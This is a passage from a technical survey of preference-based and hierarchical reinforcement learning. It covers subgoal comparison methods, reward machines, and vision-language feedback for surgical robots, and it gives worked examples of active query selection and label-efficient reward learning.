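Hierarchical guidance largely avoids the problem because the expert says which subgoal is right, and going to the elevator is right whether or not the agent can get there yet. But this requires an expert who knows the right subgoal. Comparisons require less of people, so more recent methods use them and deal with the changing low-level policy in other ways.

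### MENTOR: comparing subgoals within reach

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *MENTOR*, separate the question of whether a subgoal leads in the right direction from the question of whether the agent can reach it. People answer the first question, and the system estimates the answer to the second. Training repeats these steps:

1. The high-level policy proposes subgoals, and the low-level policy tries to reach them.
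2. People compare pairs of subgoals from recent episodes, and a reward model learns from the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. This model supplies the high-level reward.
3. A second network learns to estimate how many steps separate two states, as a fraction of the episode. It treats any subgoal that the agent failed to reach as being at the maximum distance, 1.
4. The high-level policy trains on the learned reward minus a penalty for subgoals beyond a distance limit k.
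5. The system tests the low-level policy on new subgoals. It raises k if the success rate is high and lowers k if the rate is low.

The high-level reward for a subgoal at distance d is

learned reward − α × max(d − k, 0),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose k is 0.3. A subgoal next to the final goal has a learned reward of 0.9 and a distance of 0.8, while a nearby doorway has a learned reward of 0.5 and a distance of 0.25. With α = 1, they get 0.4 and 0.5, so the doorway wins. If k rises to 0.5, the distant subgoal gets 0.6 and wins, although it is still out of reach. Keeping the doorway ahead would now require α to be above 1.33. MENTOR therefore adjusts α during training, raising it when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise.

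The limit matters most when the direct route is blocked. In one task, the agent starts in the bottom-right room of four connected rooms and has to reach the top-right room by going through the two rooms on the left. With the limit, the subgoals moved from room to room along this route, whereas without it most of them soon clustered near the final goal, where they gave the low-level policy little guidance.

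MENTOR deals with outdated judgements mainly by using only recent episodes for comparisons. The reward model then learns about the subgoals that the current policy is choosing between, not ones that the agent mastered long ago.

Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR on this navigation task and five simulated robot-arm tasks, and it generally learned faster and more reliably than the alternatives. They also measured how many episodes MENTOR needed to reach 100% success on one task with different amounts of feedback. The label totals below are approximate and calculated from the length of training.

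| Labels collected | Total labels | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,522 ± 1,441 |
| 10 every 100 episodes | 180 | 1,820 ± 261 |
| 50 every 100 episodes | 880 | 1,760 ± 277 |
| 10 every 25 episodes | 630 | 1,565 ± 128 |
| 50 every 25 episodes | 2,800 | 1,406 ± 55 |

The first 180 labels nearly halved the training time, and another 2,600 reduced it by less than a quarter. Collecting 630 labels in frequent small batches also worked better than collecting 880 in larger, less frequent ones. This fits the idea that fresh labels are more useful, but the results vary too much between runs to confirm it.

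Most of these labels came from a script that ranked subgoals higher if they were closer to the final goal. For the four rooms, the script was also given the rooms to visit and their order, which is a lot of help. Zhou and colleagues tried human labels on two tasks, with one training run each. The human labels differed from the script's on 10% to 20% of pairs, but the agent learned about as quickly as it did with the script's labels.

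MENTOR may tolerate wrong comparisons because the low-level policy never trains on the learned reward. A wrong comparison can send the agent in a poor direction, but it doesn't change what counts as reaching a subgoal. The extra networks require more computation. MENTOR took 18.6 minutes to run 1,000 episodes of a pushing task, compared with 10.8 for a simpler method, but it converged in less than a third as many episodes.

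### DIPPER: comparing whole sequences of subgoals

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compare whole sequences of subgoals instead of single ones. They treat training the high-level and low-level policies as a bilevel problem, in which the high-level policy should choose the best subgoals assuming the low-level policy has learned to reach them as well as possible. Their method, DIPPER, trains the high-level policy with direct preference optimisation and the low-level policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

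Direct preference optimisation uses the policy's own log-probabilities as an implied reward. DIPPER adds a term for how well the low-level policy can handle the subgoal:

implied reward = β log π(g | s) − λ(V − V*)

Here π(g | s) is the probability of choosing subgoal g in state s. V is the low-level policy's expected reward for pursuing that subgoal, and V* is the highest expected reward any low-level policy could achieve. The weights β and λ are set by hand. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the sums of these implied rewards over the two sequences.

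The added term weakens the push towards subgoals that the low-level policy hasn't mastered. Suppose the high-level policy assigns two sequences equal probability. Without the term, the loss would push it towards the preferred sequence with a weight of 0.5. With the term, the weight falls to 0.27 if the shortfall in low-level skill, multiplied by λ, is 1 larger for the preferred sequence than for the other.

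However, V − V* doesn't measure whether a subgoal is reachable. If a subgoal is inside a wall, no policy can reach it, so V and V* are both about zero, and so is their difference. DIPPER has to learn from the comparisons to avoid such subgoals. It also can't calculate V* exactly, so it uses the value estimate after a few extra updates instead.

DIPPER's comparisons came from a program rather than people. The program preferred whichever sequence had more subgoal periods that ended at the final goal, so two sequences that never got there would tie. Singh and colleagues argue that these labels don't become outdated because they depend only on the states that the agent reached. The labels do depend only on those states, but the low-level policy determined which states the agent reached. A good sequence of subgoals that failed because of a clumsy low-level policy keeps its poor label after that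 policy improves, so DIPPER reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The tests covered a maze, picking up a block, pushing a block, and a kitchen task that included opening a microwave and turning a gas knob. Each test used about 10,000 comparisons. On the three harder tasks, every method also received one demonstration. DIPPER outperformed all the alternatives on those three, by up to 40%, but three older hierarchical methods beat it in the maze. DIPPER did worse without the term for low-level skill.

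People in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours per task. Whole attempts would take longer to judge than the short clips in those experiments. MENTOR's 180 labels would take about 15 minutes at the same pace, so MENTOR is the more realistic choice if people do the labelling.

### Rewarding the right order with a reward machine

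Sometimes people already know the stages and their order, so they don't need to compare anything. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the current stage and rewards the agent accordingly. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations.

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
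|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Agent reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Agent steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Agent reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Agent steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and earns no reward. Walking into the office therefore earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it. A weighted sum that gave one point each for visiting the coffee and the office would give the full score even to an agent that visited them in the wrong order.

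The same step can earn different rewards at different stages, so the policy needs the current stage as an input as well as the agent's position. With the stage included, standard algorithms can solve the problem.

The machine can also speed up learning because the agent has access to the machine's rules. If the agent walks into the office without coffee, it can work out that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in the other stage, so it can learn how to deliver coffee before it has ever picked any up. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to break the task into smaller problems and to generate shaping rewards automatically.

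A reward machine has a finite number of stages, so it can require three deliveries by using extra stages, but it can't count without limit. A more common obstacle is detecting the events. This is easy in a grid where a program knows the agent's position, but it is much harder to detect a surgical instrument grasping a needle from video alone.

### Recording how far an attempt got, and when

*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes asking what the furthest phase reached in each recorded attempt was, and when the attempt first reached it. For picking up a needle, the phases are approaching it, grasping it, lifting it and holding it steadily.

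A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, used seven images from each attempt to report the furthest phase reached, when the attempt first reached it, and a confidence level. The system discarded records with low confidence or no progress. For the rest, it gave 0.20 points for reaching a grasp, 0.55 for a lift and 0.90 for success, and divided the points among the steps within 10 steps of that first arrival.

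If an attempt lifts the needle at step 40 and then drops it, steps 30 to 50 share the 0.55 points equally, about 0.026 each, and later steps get nothing extra. Grasping and lifting the needle again would add nothing, because only the first arrival at a stage counts. The policy then trains on both these records and new attempts, which receive only the sparse reward. It also imitates actions close to the arrival, unless its own estimates rate its current action higher.

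Liuchen and colleagues tested this on five simulated surgical tasks, with eight training runs for each method.

| Feedback | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Phase and first arrival, using the simulator's correct phases | 88.6 |
| Phase and first arrival, from GPT-5.4 | 75.2 |
| Score for how well images match a task description | 52.1 |
| Comparisons | 35.0 |
| Ratings | 27.9 |
| Sparse reward only | 12.3 |

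The exception was needle picking, where the image-matching score led by 75.6% to 72.5%, although phase feedback reached a higher peak later in training.

Much of the 40-point lead over comparisons probably comes from other differences between the methods. In a longer experiment, Liuchen and colleagues kept GPT-5.4, the images and the training method the same, and changed only what the model reported. The success rate was 84.2% when it reported phase and arrival, and 76.8% when it reported a single score. Most of this difference came from one task, inserting a shunt (a small tube), where the gain was 20 points. On the other four tasks, the gain was between 3 and 6 points.

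Timing seems to matter. On needle picking, the full method succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 56% for a version that used the phases but not the arrival times or the weights based on them. The gain is encouraging because GPT-5.4's answers were only roughly right. Depending on the task, it named the exact phase in 33% to 58% of attempts and came within one phase in 73% to 91%.

The main results also depend on a good source of recorded attempts. These came from a policy trained on a detailed reward with access to the simulator's internal state, the kind of reward the method is meant to make unnecessary. In a separate test, recordings from that policy led to 85% success, recordings from a policy trained only on sparse reward led to 73%, and recordings of random behaviour led to 34%. So the method can work without the detailed reward, but the recordings have to contain some useful progress,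 even if few are complete successes. In a peg-transfer task, only 22% of the recorded attempts succeeded, but 72% reached a grasp, and the final policy succeeded 73% of the time.

On a real robot, Liuchen and colleagues used 97 recorded attempts at picking up a block. The trained policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 when the model scored every frame separately and 6 when the credit was spread over the whole attempt. A surgeon could answer the same two questions without any other change to the method, but nobody has tested whether surgeons would do better than the model.

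### Judging parts of a task that is too long to judge whole

Some tasks take a long time to judge, even when a person assesses only the final result. A person judging a summary of a 100,000-word novel would first have to spend about seven hours reading the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 summarise short sections of a book, then summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

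People wrote example summaries for these smaller tasks and compared the model's attempts at them. The researchers trained the model to imitate the examples and used the comparisons to fit a reward model. The labellers could work quickly without reading the whole book because they could rely on the model's earlier summaries. The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they were as good as summaries written by people. Another model, given only these summaries, also did well on a test of questions about books and film scripts.

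Errors can accumulate with this approach. If each round of summarising preserves an important fact 90% of the time, the fact survives three rounds only 73% of the time. A labeller who compares a summary only with the summaries it was based on can't notice that one of them was already wrong. Some details also become important only later. For example, a summary of the second chapter of a detective story may reasonably leave out a clue that a summary of the whole book should include. A developer who collects feedback this way should therefore ask people who have read the whole book to check at least some of the final summaries.

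## Choosing which comparisons to request

Labels for many pairs of trajectories barely improve a reward model. In some pairs, the model can already predict which trajectory the person will prefer. In others, the two look so alike that the person has to guess. Active preference elicitation means choosing the pairs whose labels should help most, to get more from a small number of labels.

### The question loop

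Most methods start from a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to obstacles. Instead of a single estimate of the weights, they keep a probability distribution over all the weights that might be right. Learning then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of possible rewards from the current distribution.
2. Use the sample to choose a query.
3. Show the person the two trajectories and record the answer.
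4. Multiply the probability of each reward by the probability it gave to that answer, then rescale so that the total is 1.

Suppose only two reward functions are possible and they are equally likely. The first gives a 90% chance that the person prefers trajectory A to B, and the second gives 10%. If the person picks A, the probabilities of the two reward functions become 90% and 10%.

In practice, step 2 picks the best single question each time. Planning the whole series of questions would be ideal, but that problem is too hard to solve exactly.

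### Volume removal

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues chose the question that would remove the most probability in step 4, before the rescaling, which they called volume removal. In a simulated driving task, this method found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) demonstrated a flaw in the rule using the extreme case of two identical trajectories. Every reward function then gives each trajectory a 50% chance of being chosen. The table compares such a query with the one above, assuming that the person answers A.

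| | Rewards predict opposite answers | Identical trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| First reward before rescaling | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Second reward before rescaling | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Probability removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probabilities after rescaling | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Both queries remove half the probability, but with identical trajectories both rewards lose the same share, so the answer leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no query with K options can remove more than 1 − 1/K of the probability on average, and that K identical trajectories always reach this maximum. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on another query before it finds one with identical trajectories.

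Even when the trajectories differ, they can be too similar to judge. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. With volume removal, the robot might ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, because the answer would rule out half the range, but nobody could see the difference. A choice between 3 and 7 would split the range at the same point and be much easier to answer.

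### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query with the highest information gain. For a query with two options, this is

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

Here p is the probability that a reward gives to the answer A, and both averages run over the current distribution of rewards. H is the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an answer is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

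The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would be unsure even if the system knew the true reward. The best query is therefore one that the system can't predict but the person can answer easily.

In the example with two rewards, the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, so the first term is H(0.5) = 1 bit. The second term is the average of H(0.9) and H(0.1), which are both 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. With identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

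Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket. The system learned the reward faster with information gain on all of them. Information gain also did better when the person could answer "about equal", an option that stops identical trajectories from being the best choice under volume removal. They then tested the rules on people, 15 with simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier on every task. On the two tasks where they compared the resulting behaviour, they also preferred what the robot had learned from information gain. A later paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports the same advantage.

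Information gain can also determine when the system stops asking questions. The developer sets the minimum number of bits each question must be expected to yield, and the system stops when no question meets its minimum. If the person in the example has picked A once, repeating the question would yield only 0.21 bits, so with a minimum of 0.3 bits the system would not ask it again. It is hard to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of someone's time.

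Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this stopping rule is optimal, but the proof treats later questions as if the system had to fix them in advance. Suppose three rewards have probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, people never make mistakes, and each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. The best first question separates the likely reward from the other two and yields an average of 0.47 bits, so the rule stops without asking it. However, the answer has a 10% chance of leaving the two unlikely rewards tied, and a second question would then yield a full bit. Asking the first question, and the second only if needed, has an expected net gain of 0.47 − 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.02 bits. The loss from stopping is tiny here, but the rule can stop too early when a surprising answer would make later questions more informative.

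### Ensemble disagreement

A neural network has far too many weights for an exact version of this calculation. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a handful of reward models that differ in their random starting values or in the labels they were fitted to. The system requests comparisons for the pairs on which their predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues chose queries this way in 2017 and found that it made learning worse on some tasks.

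One reason is that disagreement measures how far apart the predictions are, but not how easily a person could answer. Take an ensemble of two models and two candidate pairs:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.029 | 0.17 |

Choosing by disagreement favours the first pair because its predictions have higher variance. But both models predict that the person will be unsure about that pair, so the answer would be noisy. The second pair would yield about 45% more information. Some systems instead pick the pair whose average prediction is closest to 0.5. This is worse still, because it treats predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 the same as two predictions of 0.5.

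A developer can avoid this error by applying the information-gain formula to the ensemble's predictions, which takes almost no extra computation, but this won't help if the predictions are wrong about people. One network may be confident that the person prefers 4.9 metres per second, and another may be just as confident about 5.1. The formula then gives the pair a high score, although a real person would be guessing. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of information gain depends on how accurately it models the person.

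Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *UBP2* that disagreement between models mixes uncertainty from randomness in the data with uncertainty from having too little data, and that more labels remove only the latter. For their reward models, they use a measure that separates the two.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

Choosing comparisons by information gain can waste the person's time. It values all reductions in uncertainty about the weights equally, even when a question only distinguishes between sets of weights that lead to the same behaviour.

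For example, a developer might train a household robot in a simulator with stairs and then use it in a flat without them. The robot doesn't know whether its owner prefers it to move quickly or slowly, or to keep to the left or right on stairs, and all four combinations are equally likely. People answer the stairs question correctly 95% of the time and the speed question 80% of the time, so the information gain is 0.71 bits for stairs and 0.28 bits for speed. If the robot chose the question with the higher information gain, it would ask about stairs, even though the answer wouldn't affect how it should move in the flat.

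Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the developer say what matters. The developer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two rewards are in their effects. The system then picks the query with the highest value of

Σ E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers q, and w and w′ are independent draws from the current distribution. This is the similarity that two rewards drawn at random would have, on average, after the person answers. When it is high, the rewards that remain plausible agree on what matters, even if their weights differ.

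For the robot in the flat, let f be 1 if two rewards agree about speed and 0 otherwise. The expected similarity is 0.5 before any question. The stairs question leaves it at 0.5, while the speed question raises it to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the robot now asks about speed.

Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their formula. They tried three versions of f. The first measures whether two rewards predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and the second measures whether they rate a set of trajectories similarly. The third is a published distance between rewards that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy, such as potential-based shaping. For the first two, the developer can use comparisons or trajectories from the environment where the robot will work.

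An earlier method, from Wilde, Kulić and Smith in 2020, picks two plausible rewards for which optimizing the wrong one would give poor results, and shows the person the best trajectory under each. This also focuses on behaviour, but it requires solving the task for each candidate reward, whereas the newer formula needs only a way to score similarity.

Ellis and colleagues' new method beat information gain in three experiments that used simulated answers and tested the learned reward in a different setting from the one where it was learned. The first used artificial data with 15 features. In the second, a robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon, and the test used a different model of arm. In the third, the system learned 50 made-up views of good writing from comparisons of Reddit comments about pets' health, then applied them to Reddit comments about philosophy.

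The Reddit experiment is only indirect evidence about language models, because it trained none and its reward was a weighted sum of 11 ready-made measures, such as reading difficulty and offensiveness. A reward model for a language model is a large neural network, which Ellis and colleagues leave to future work. The idea should still apply to language models, because a developer who wants a better medical assistant gains little from resolving the reward model's uncertainty about poetry. For an ensemble of reward models, f could measure how often two of them agree on which of two medical answers is better.

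### Asking about what people neglected

A robot often has demonstrations before it asks any questions, and these demonstrations can mislead it. Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but ignore how close the arm passes to a person. If the arm happens to always pass close by, the robot infers that being close is good. Its first questions are then used up correcting that mistake.

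Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start by sorting the features into three groups. An earlier method of theirs uses the variance in the demonstrations to find features that the person neglected. A language model, GPT-5.2, picks out irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot then corrects its starting distribution over the weights, which it approximates with a normal distribution:

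- **Well-taught features** keep the estimates from the demonstrations.
- **Neglected features** get a flat distribution, so that only the person's answers determine their weights.
- **Irrelevant features** get weights close to zero. The robot asks the language model ten times about each feature, and holds the weight closer to zero the more often the model calls the feature irrelevant.

The robot still chooses queries by information gain. Since most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, it tends to pick trajectories that differ in those features.

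The robot can also explain each query, for example by telling the user that it is uncertain about the distance to the person and would like them to focus on it. Its Bradley-Terry formula then counts only that feature. Suppose trajectory A is 1 point better than B on distance but 2 points worse on keeping the cup upright. The chance that the user prefers A is 27% under the ordinary formula and 73% under the distance-only one. If the user ignores the instruction and picks B for its upright cup, the robot will wrongly take this as evidence about distance.

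Merker and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people on two tasks, carrying coffee past a laptop and carrying a sharp utensil past a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. They tried neglecting each relevant feature on its own and each pair of them, for 20 cases in total. They scored the method by the true reward of the trajectories the robot rated highest.

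On average, the corrected distribution beat standard information gain by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the stove cases. Setting only the irrelevant features close to zero helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

The explanations did less well in simulation. When the person had neglected one feature, the explanations helped at first, but the score fell as the robot asked more questions. If every answer concerns distance to the person, the robot never learns how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. Adding explanations to the standard method made it worse in the long run.

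Twelve people then took part in a study of the coffee task. Each tried the standard and corrected distributions, both with and without explanations, and answered ten questions on each of two tasks per combination. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount when used alone and by more when used together.

So explanations alone helped real people but not simulated ones, probably because a simulated person weighs every feature correctly without help, while a real person has trouble watching four things at once. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with explanations, and their average workload score fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But participants didn't clearly prefer having the explanations. One liked balancing the features without being told where to look, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

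The study has important limits. The demonstrations came from a simulation that ignored one feature completely, and the robot knew which feature it was. In practice, the robot would have to work this out and could be wrong. Merker and colleagues also told participants what the robot should care about, so the results measure how well the robot recovered a stated goal, not how well it learned people's own preferences.

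They also compared the workload of answering questions with that of guiding the robot's arm by hand, which other people had done in an earlier study. Answering questions was much less physically demanding, but the difference in overall workload could have been due to chance.

### Choosing from recorded behaviour

Sometimes a developer has a large collection of recorded attempts but can't run new ones, often because trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. The system then has to choose its queries from the recordings.

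Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train several reward models on the answers so far and use each to train a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state. OPRIDE asks about the pair of recordings on which two value functions disagree most about the difference in value:

|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

Suppose the first value function gives A 10 and B 4, while the second gives A 5 and B 9. The first function's value is 5 higher for A and 5 lower for B, so the score is |5 − (−5)| = 10. This equals the 6 points by which the first function favours A plus the 4 by which the second favours B. If the second instead gave A 5 and B −1, the score would be 0. The functions would still give different values for both A and B, but both would put A ahead by 6, and a comparison can only reveal the difference between A and B.

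Using values instead of rewards focuses the questions on differences that affect the best policy, because reward models may differ on many kinds of bad behaviour that no sensible policy would choose. OPRIDE also guards against errors in the learned reward by lowering the discount factor where the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less.

With only ten answers per task, OPRIDE had the highest score on eight of ten simulated robot-arm tasks and averaged 65.3, against 57.0 for the next best method. Its lead was smaller on maze tasks, where it averaged 56.8 against 52.8.

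Yang and colleagues also changed only the rule for choosing queries and kept the discount adjustment.

| Task | Random | Ensemble disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Pressing a button | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
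| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

Random queries beat ensemble disagreement on four of the seven tasks and did slightly better on average (58 against 57). With so few answers, the reward models have learned very little, so their disagreement may be mostly noise. OPRIDE averaged 83, but nearly two-thirds of its lead over random queries came from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping. On sweeping, a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 29.0, about the same as one trained with ten random queries, so those ten answers seem not to have helped.

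### Exploring to find better questions

If the agent can still act, it can create new trajectories to ask about. This matters early on, when most behaviour is bad and comparing two useless attempts gives little information.

UBP2, the method from Nabail and colleagues, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to plan. It scores each plan by its expected reward plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the long-term value. For example, with a bonus weight of 0.5, a plan with an expected reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 5.25, while a plan with an expected reward of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 5.5. The agent tries the second plan because it may turn out better and the agent will learn more from it either way. Once the label budget is spent, the agent stops planning and follows its learned policy.

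UBP2 follows the same principle, choosing pairs with both a high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward. It searches all the stored attempts rather than a small random batch.

On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with simulated answers, UBP2 averaged a 76.1% success rate over training. A version without the bonuses or the query rule reached 62.6%, and two older methods reached about 61%. Removing only the query rule lowered the average to 69.3%, and removing only the bonus for uncertainty about the environment lowered it to 69.8%. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward made almost no difference (75.5%). This suggests that how the agent chooses its questions matters more than seeking out uncertain rewards while acting.

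Nabail and colleagues also tested two common alternatives to their query rule, disagreement and entropy. The entropy rule favours pairs with unpredictable answers. Both alternatives did worse than the original rule on the harder tasks. With entropy, the average success rate on opening a door was 0.1%.

### Asking several questions at once

Choosing queries one at a time makes people wait, because the system must update its distribution and search for the next query after every answer. It also stops several people from answering at once. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) choose queries in batches instead. They note that participants in an earlier study had complained that one-at-a-time methods were slow.

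A batch needs queries that are both informative and different from each other. Picking the highest-scoring queries doesn't work well because they are often nearly the same. In the example with two rewards, asking the 0.53-bit question twice yields 0.53 + 0.21 = 0.74 bits, while asking two equally good questions about unrelated features yields 1.06 bits.

Biyik and colleagues balance informativeness and variety with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that makes varied sets more likely. It gives each set of queries a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two queries with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0.19 if s is 0.9 and 0.99 if s is 0.1. A developer can also scale the matrix to make informative queries more likely to be included. This method outperformed the other batch methods they compared.

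Larger batches reduce waiting but usually need more answers in total, because all the questions in a batch are chosen before any are answered. For one person teaching a robot, a batch of five or ten is probably a reasonable compromise. Language-model developers often have many people labelling at once, so they have little choice but to use large batches, and varying the questions within a batch then matters more than finding the single best one.

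### When random questions do as well

Choosing comparisons well helps more when informative pairs are rare. If one random pair in 20 is informative, choosing well could reduce the number of comparisons a developer needs to request by a factor of up to 20, but if half are informative, it can reduce the number by a factor of two at most.

Merker and colleagues saw this in a test where a robot arm carried a knife past a cat. When the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, random questions produced behaviour much like that of their own method. The available trajectories held the knife at many angles, so almost any pair gave some information about direction. When the neglected feature was distance to the cat, the knife passed closer to the cat with random questions than with their method. Few trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so comparisons that showed how to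 balance the two were rare.

Random questions can also match or beat questions chosen by a poor rule. They did as well as ensemble disagreement in the OPRIDE tests. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, they led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal and only slightly more than information gain.

Before building an elaborate method for choosing pairs, a developer can estimate how many questions it would save. The developer can train a small ensemble on a few dozen answers about random pairs, then calculate the information gain for several hundred new random pairs. If the average is 0.3 bits and the highest is 0.5, choosing well would save at most about 40% of the questions at that stage, and random pairs may be good enough. If the average is 0.02 bits, most random questions would waste people's time.

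## Getting more from a small number of labels

A robot task can need hundreds or thousands of human answers, even when the questions are well chosen. A developer can reduce that number by letting the agent explore before anyone judges it, having a machine label some of the pairs, reusing answers from earlier tasks, or changing how the compared responses are generated.

### Exploring before the first question

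An untrained agent moves at random, so its first clips give people little to choose between. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before asking for any feedback. During this phase it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

reward = ln(distance to the k-th nearest stored state)

Before scaling, a state earns a reward of 0.69 if its k-th nearest neighbour is 2 units away, and −0.69 if that neighbour is 0.5 units away. The clips show a variety of movements by the time people start labelling them, which saves labels at the start of training.

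PEBBLE's learning algorithm also trains on stored past steps, each saved with the reward it received at the time. PEBBLE recalculates all of these rewards whenever the reward model changes. Otherwise, if a step first received 0.8 but would receive 0.2 after new labels, the policy would keep learning from the 0.8. Reusing old attempts mainly saves practice time. The 2017 experiments used algorithms that learn only from fresh attempts, which avoids outdated rewards but requires many more steps.

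With 1,400 simulated answers on each of three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method didn't match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more answers. On a four-legged robot, rescoring alone helped a lot, and adding exploration helped further. Lee and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers of their own. The 2017 backflip took 900 answers, though the comparison is rough.

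### Using the reward model's own predictions

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. A pseudo-label is the reward model's own prediction about a pair, used in training as if a person had supplied it. SURF samples ten unlabelled pairs for every labelled one and uses a prediction only if its probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks.

SURF uses the reward model's confident predictions on pairs of full clips as labels, then trains the model on shorter pieces cropped from those clips. Training on the full clips would change the model little, because with the Bradley-Terry loss a prediction of 0.99 produces only a fiftieth of the gradient of an undecided pair. If the model gives the cropped pair only 0.80, the gradient is 20 times as large, and the model learns to judge the two versions consistently.

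SURF also crops the clips that people have labelled. Two 60-step clips, each cropped to 50 steps, give 11 × 11 = 121 versions of one comparison. These versions overlap so much that they provide far less information than 121 separate labels. Cropping assumes that the person would still prefer the same clip, which may not hold if the crop removes the decisive moment, such as a drawer sliding shut.

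With 400 answers, SURF performed as well as training on the true reward on a window-opening task, where PEBBLE had needed 2,500. On a walking task with 100 answers, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. The gains were largest with 50 or 100 answers.

Pseudo-labels reduce the number of labels needed for pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly, but they can't correct a confident mistake. Lowering SURF's confidence threshold for pseudo-labels to 0.95 made it perform worse. All the preference labels in the experiments came from a program that followed the true reward perfectly, so a developer using human labels should expect more confident mistakes than Park and colleagues saw.

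### Asking people only about doubtful pairs

A separate model can provide labels from the start, before the reward model has learned anything. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a vision-language embedding, a model that converts images and text into vectors that point in similar directions when their meanings match. Their method, ROVED, also needs an oracle, meaning a more reliable but more expensive source of answers, such as a person or a large vision-language model. It works as follows:

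1. The agent explores as in PEBBLE, and the oracle labels 250 pairs to start training the reward model and the embedding.
2. Every 3,000 steps, the system picks 128 pairs of 50-step segments. The embedding measures how well each image matches a description such as "open the door", and prefers the segment with the higher total.
3. The system compares these labels with the reward model's predictions. It keeps a label if the two roughly agree and reverses it if the reward model gives it less than a 0.1% chance.
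4. The remaining pairs count as uncertain, and the oracle labels up to 32 of them.
5. The reward model trains on all these labels. The embedding trains on the oracle's answers, and also learns to predict the robot's action from the images before and after it.

Step 5 updates only two small added networks, so tuning the embedding takes little compute. Predicting actions helps the embedding adapt to new behaviour as the policy improves. Without action prediction in the training, the success rate rose at first and then fell.

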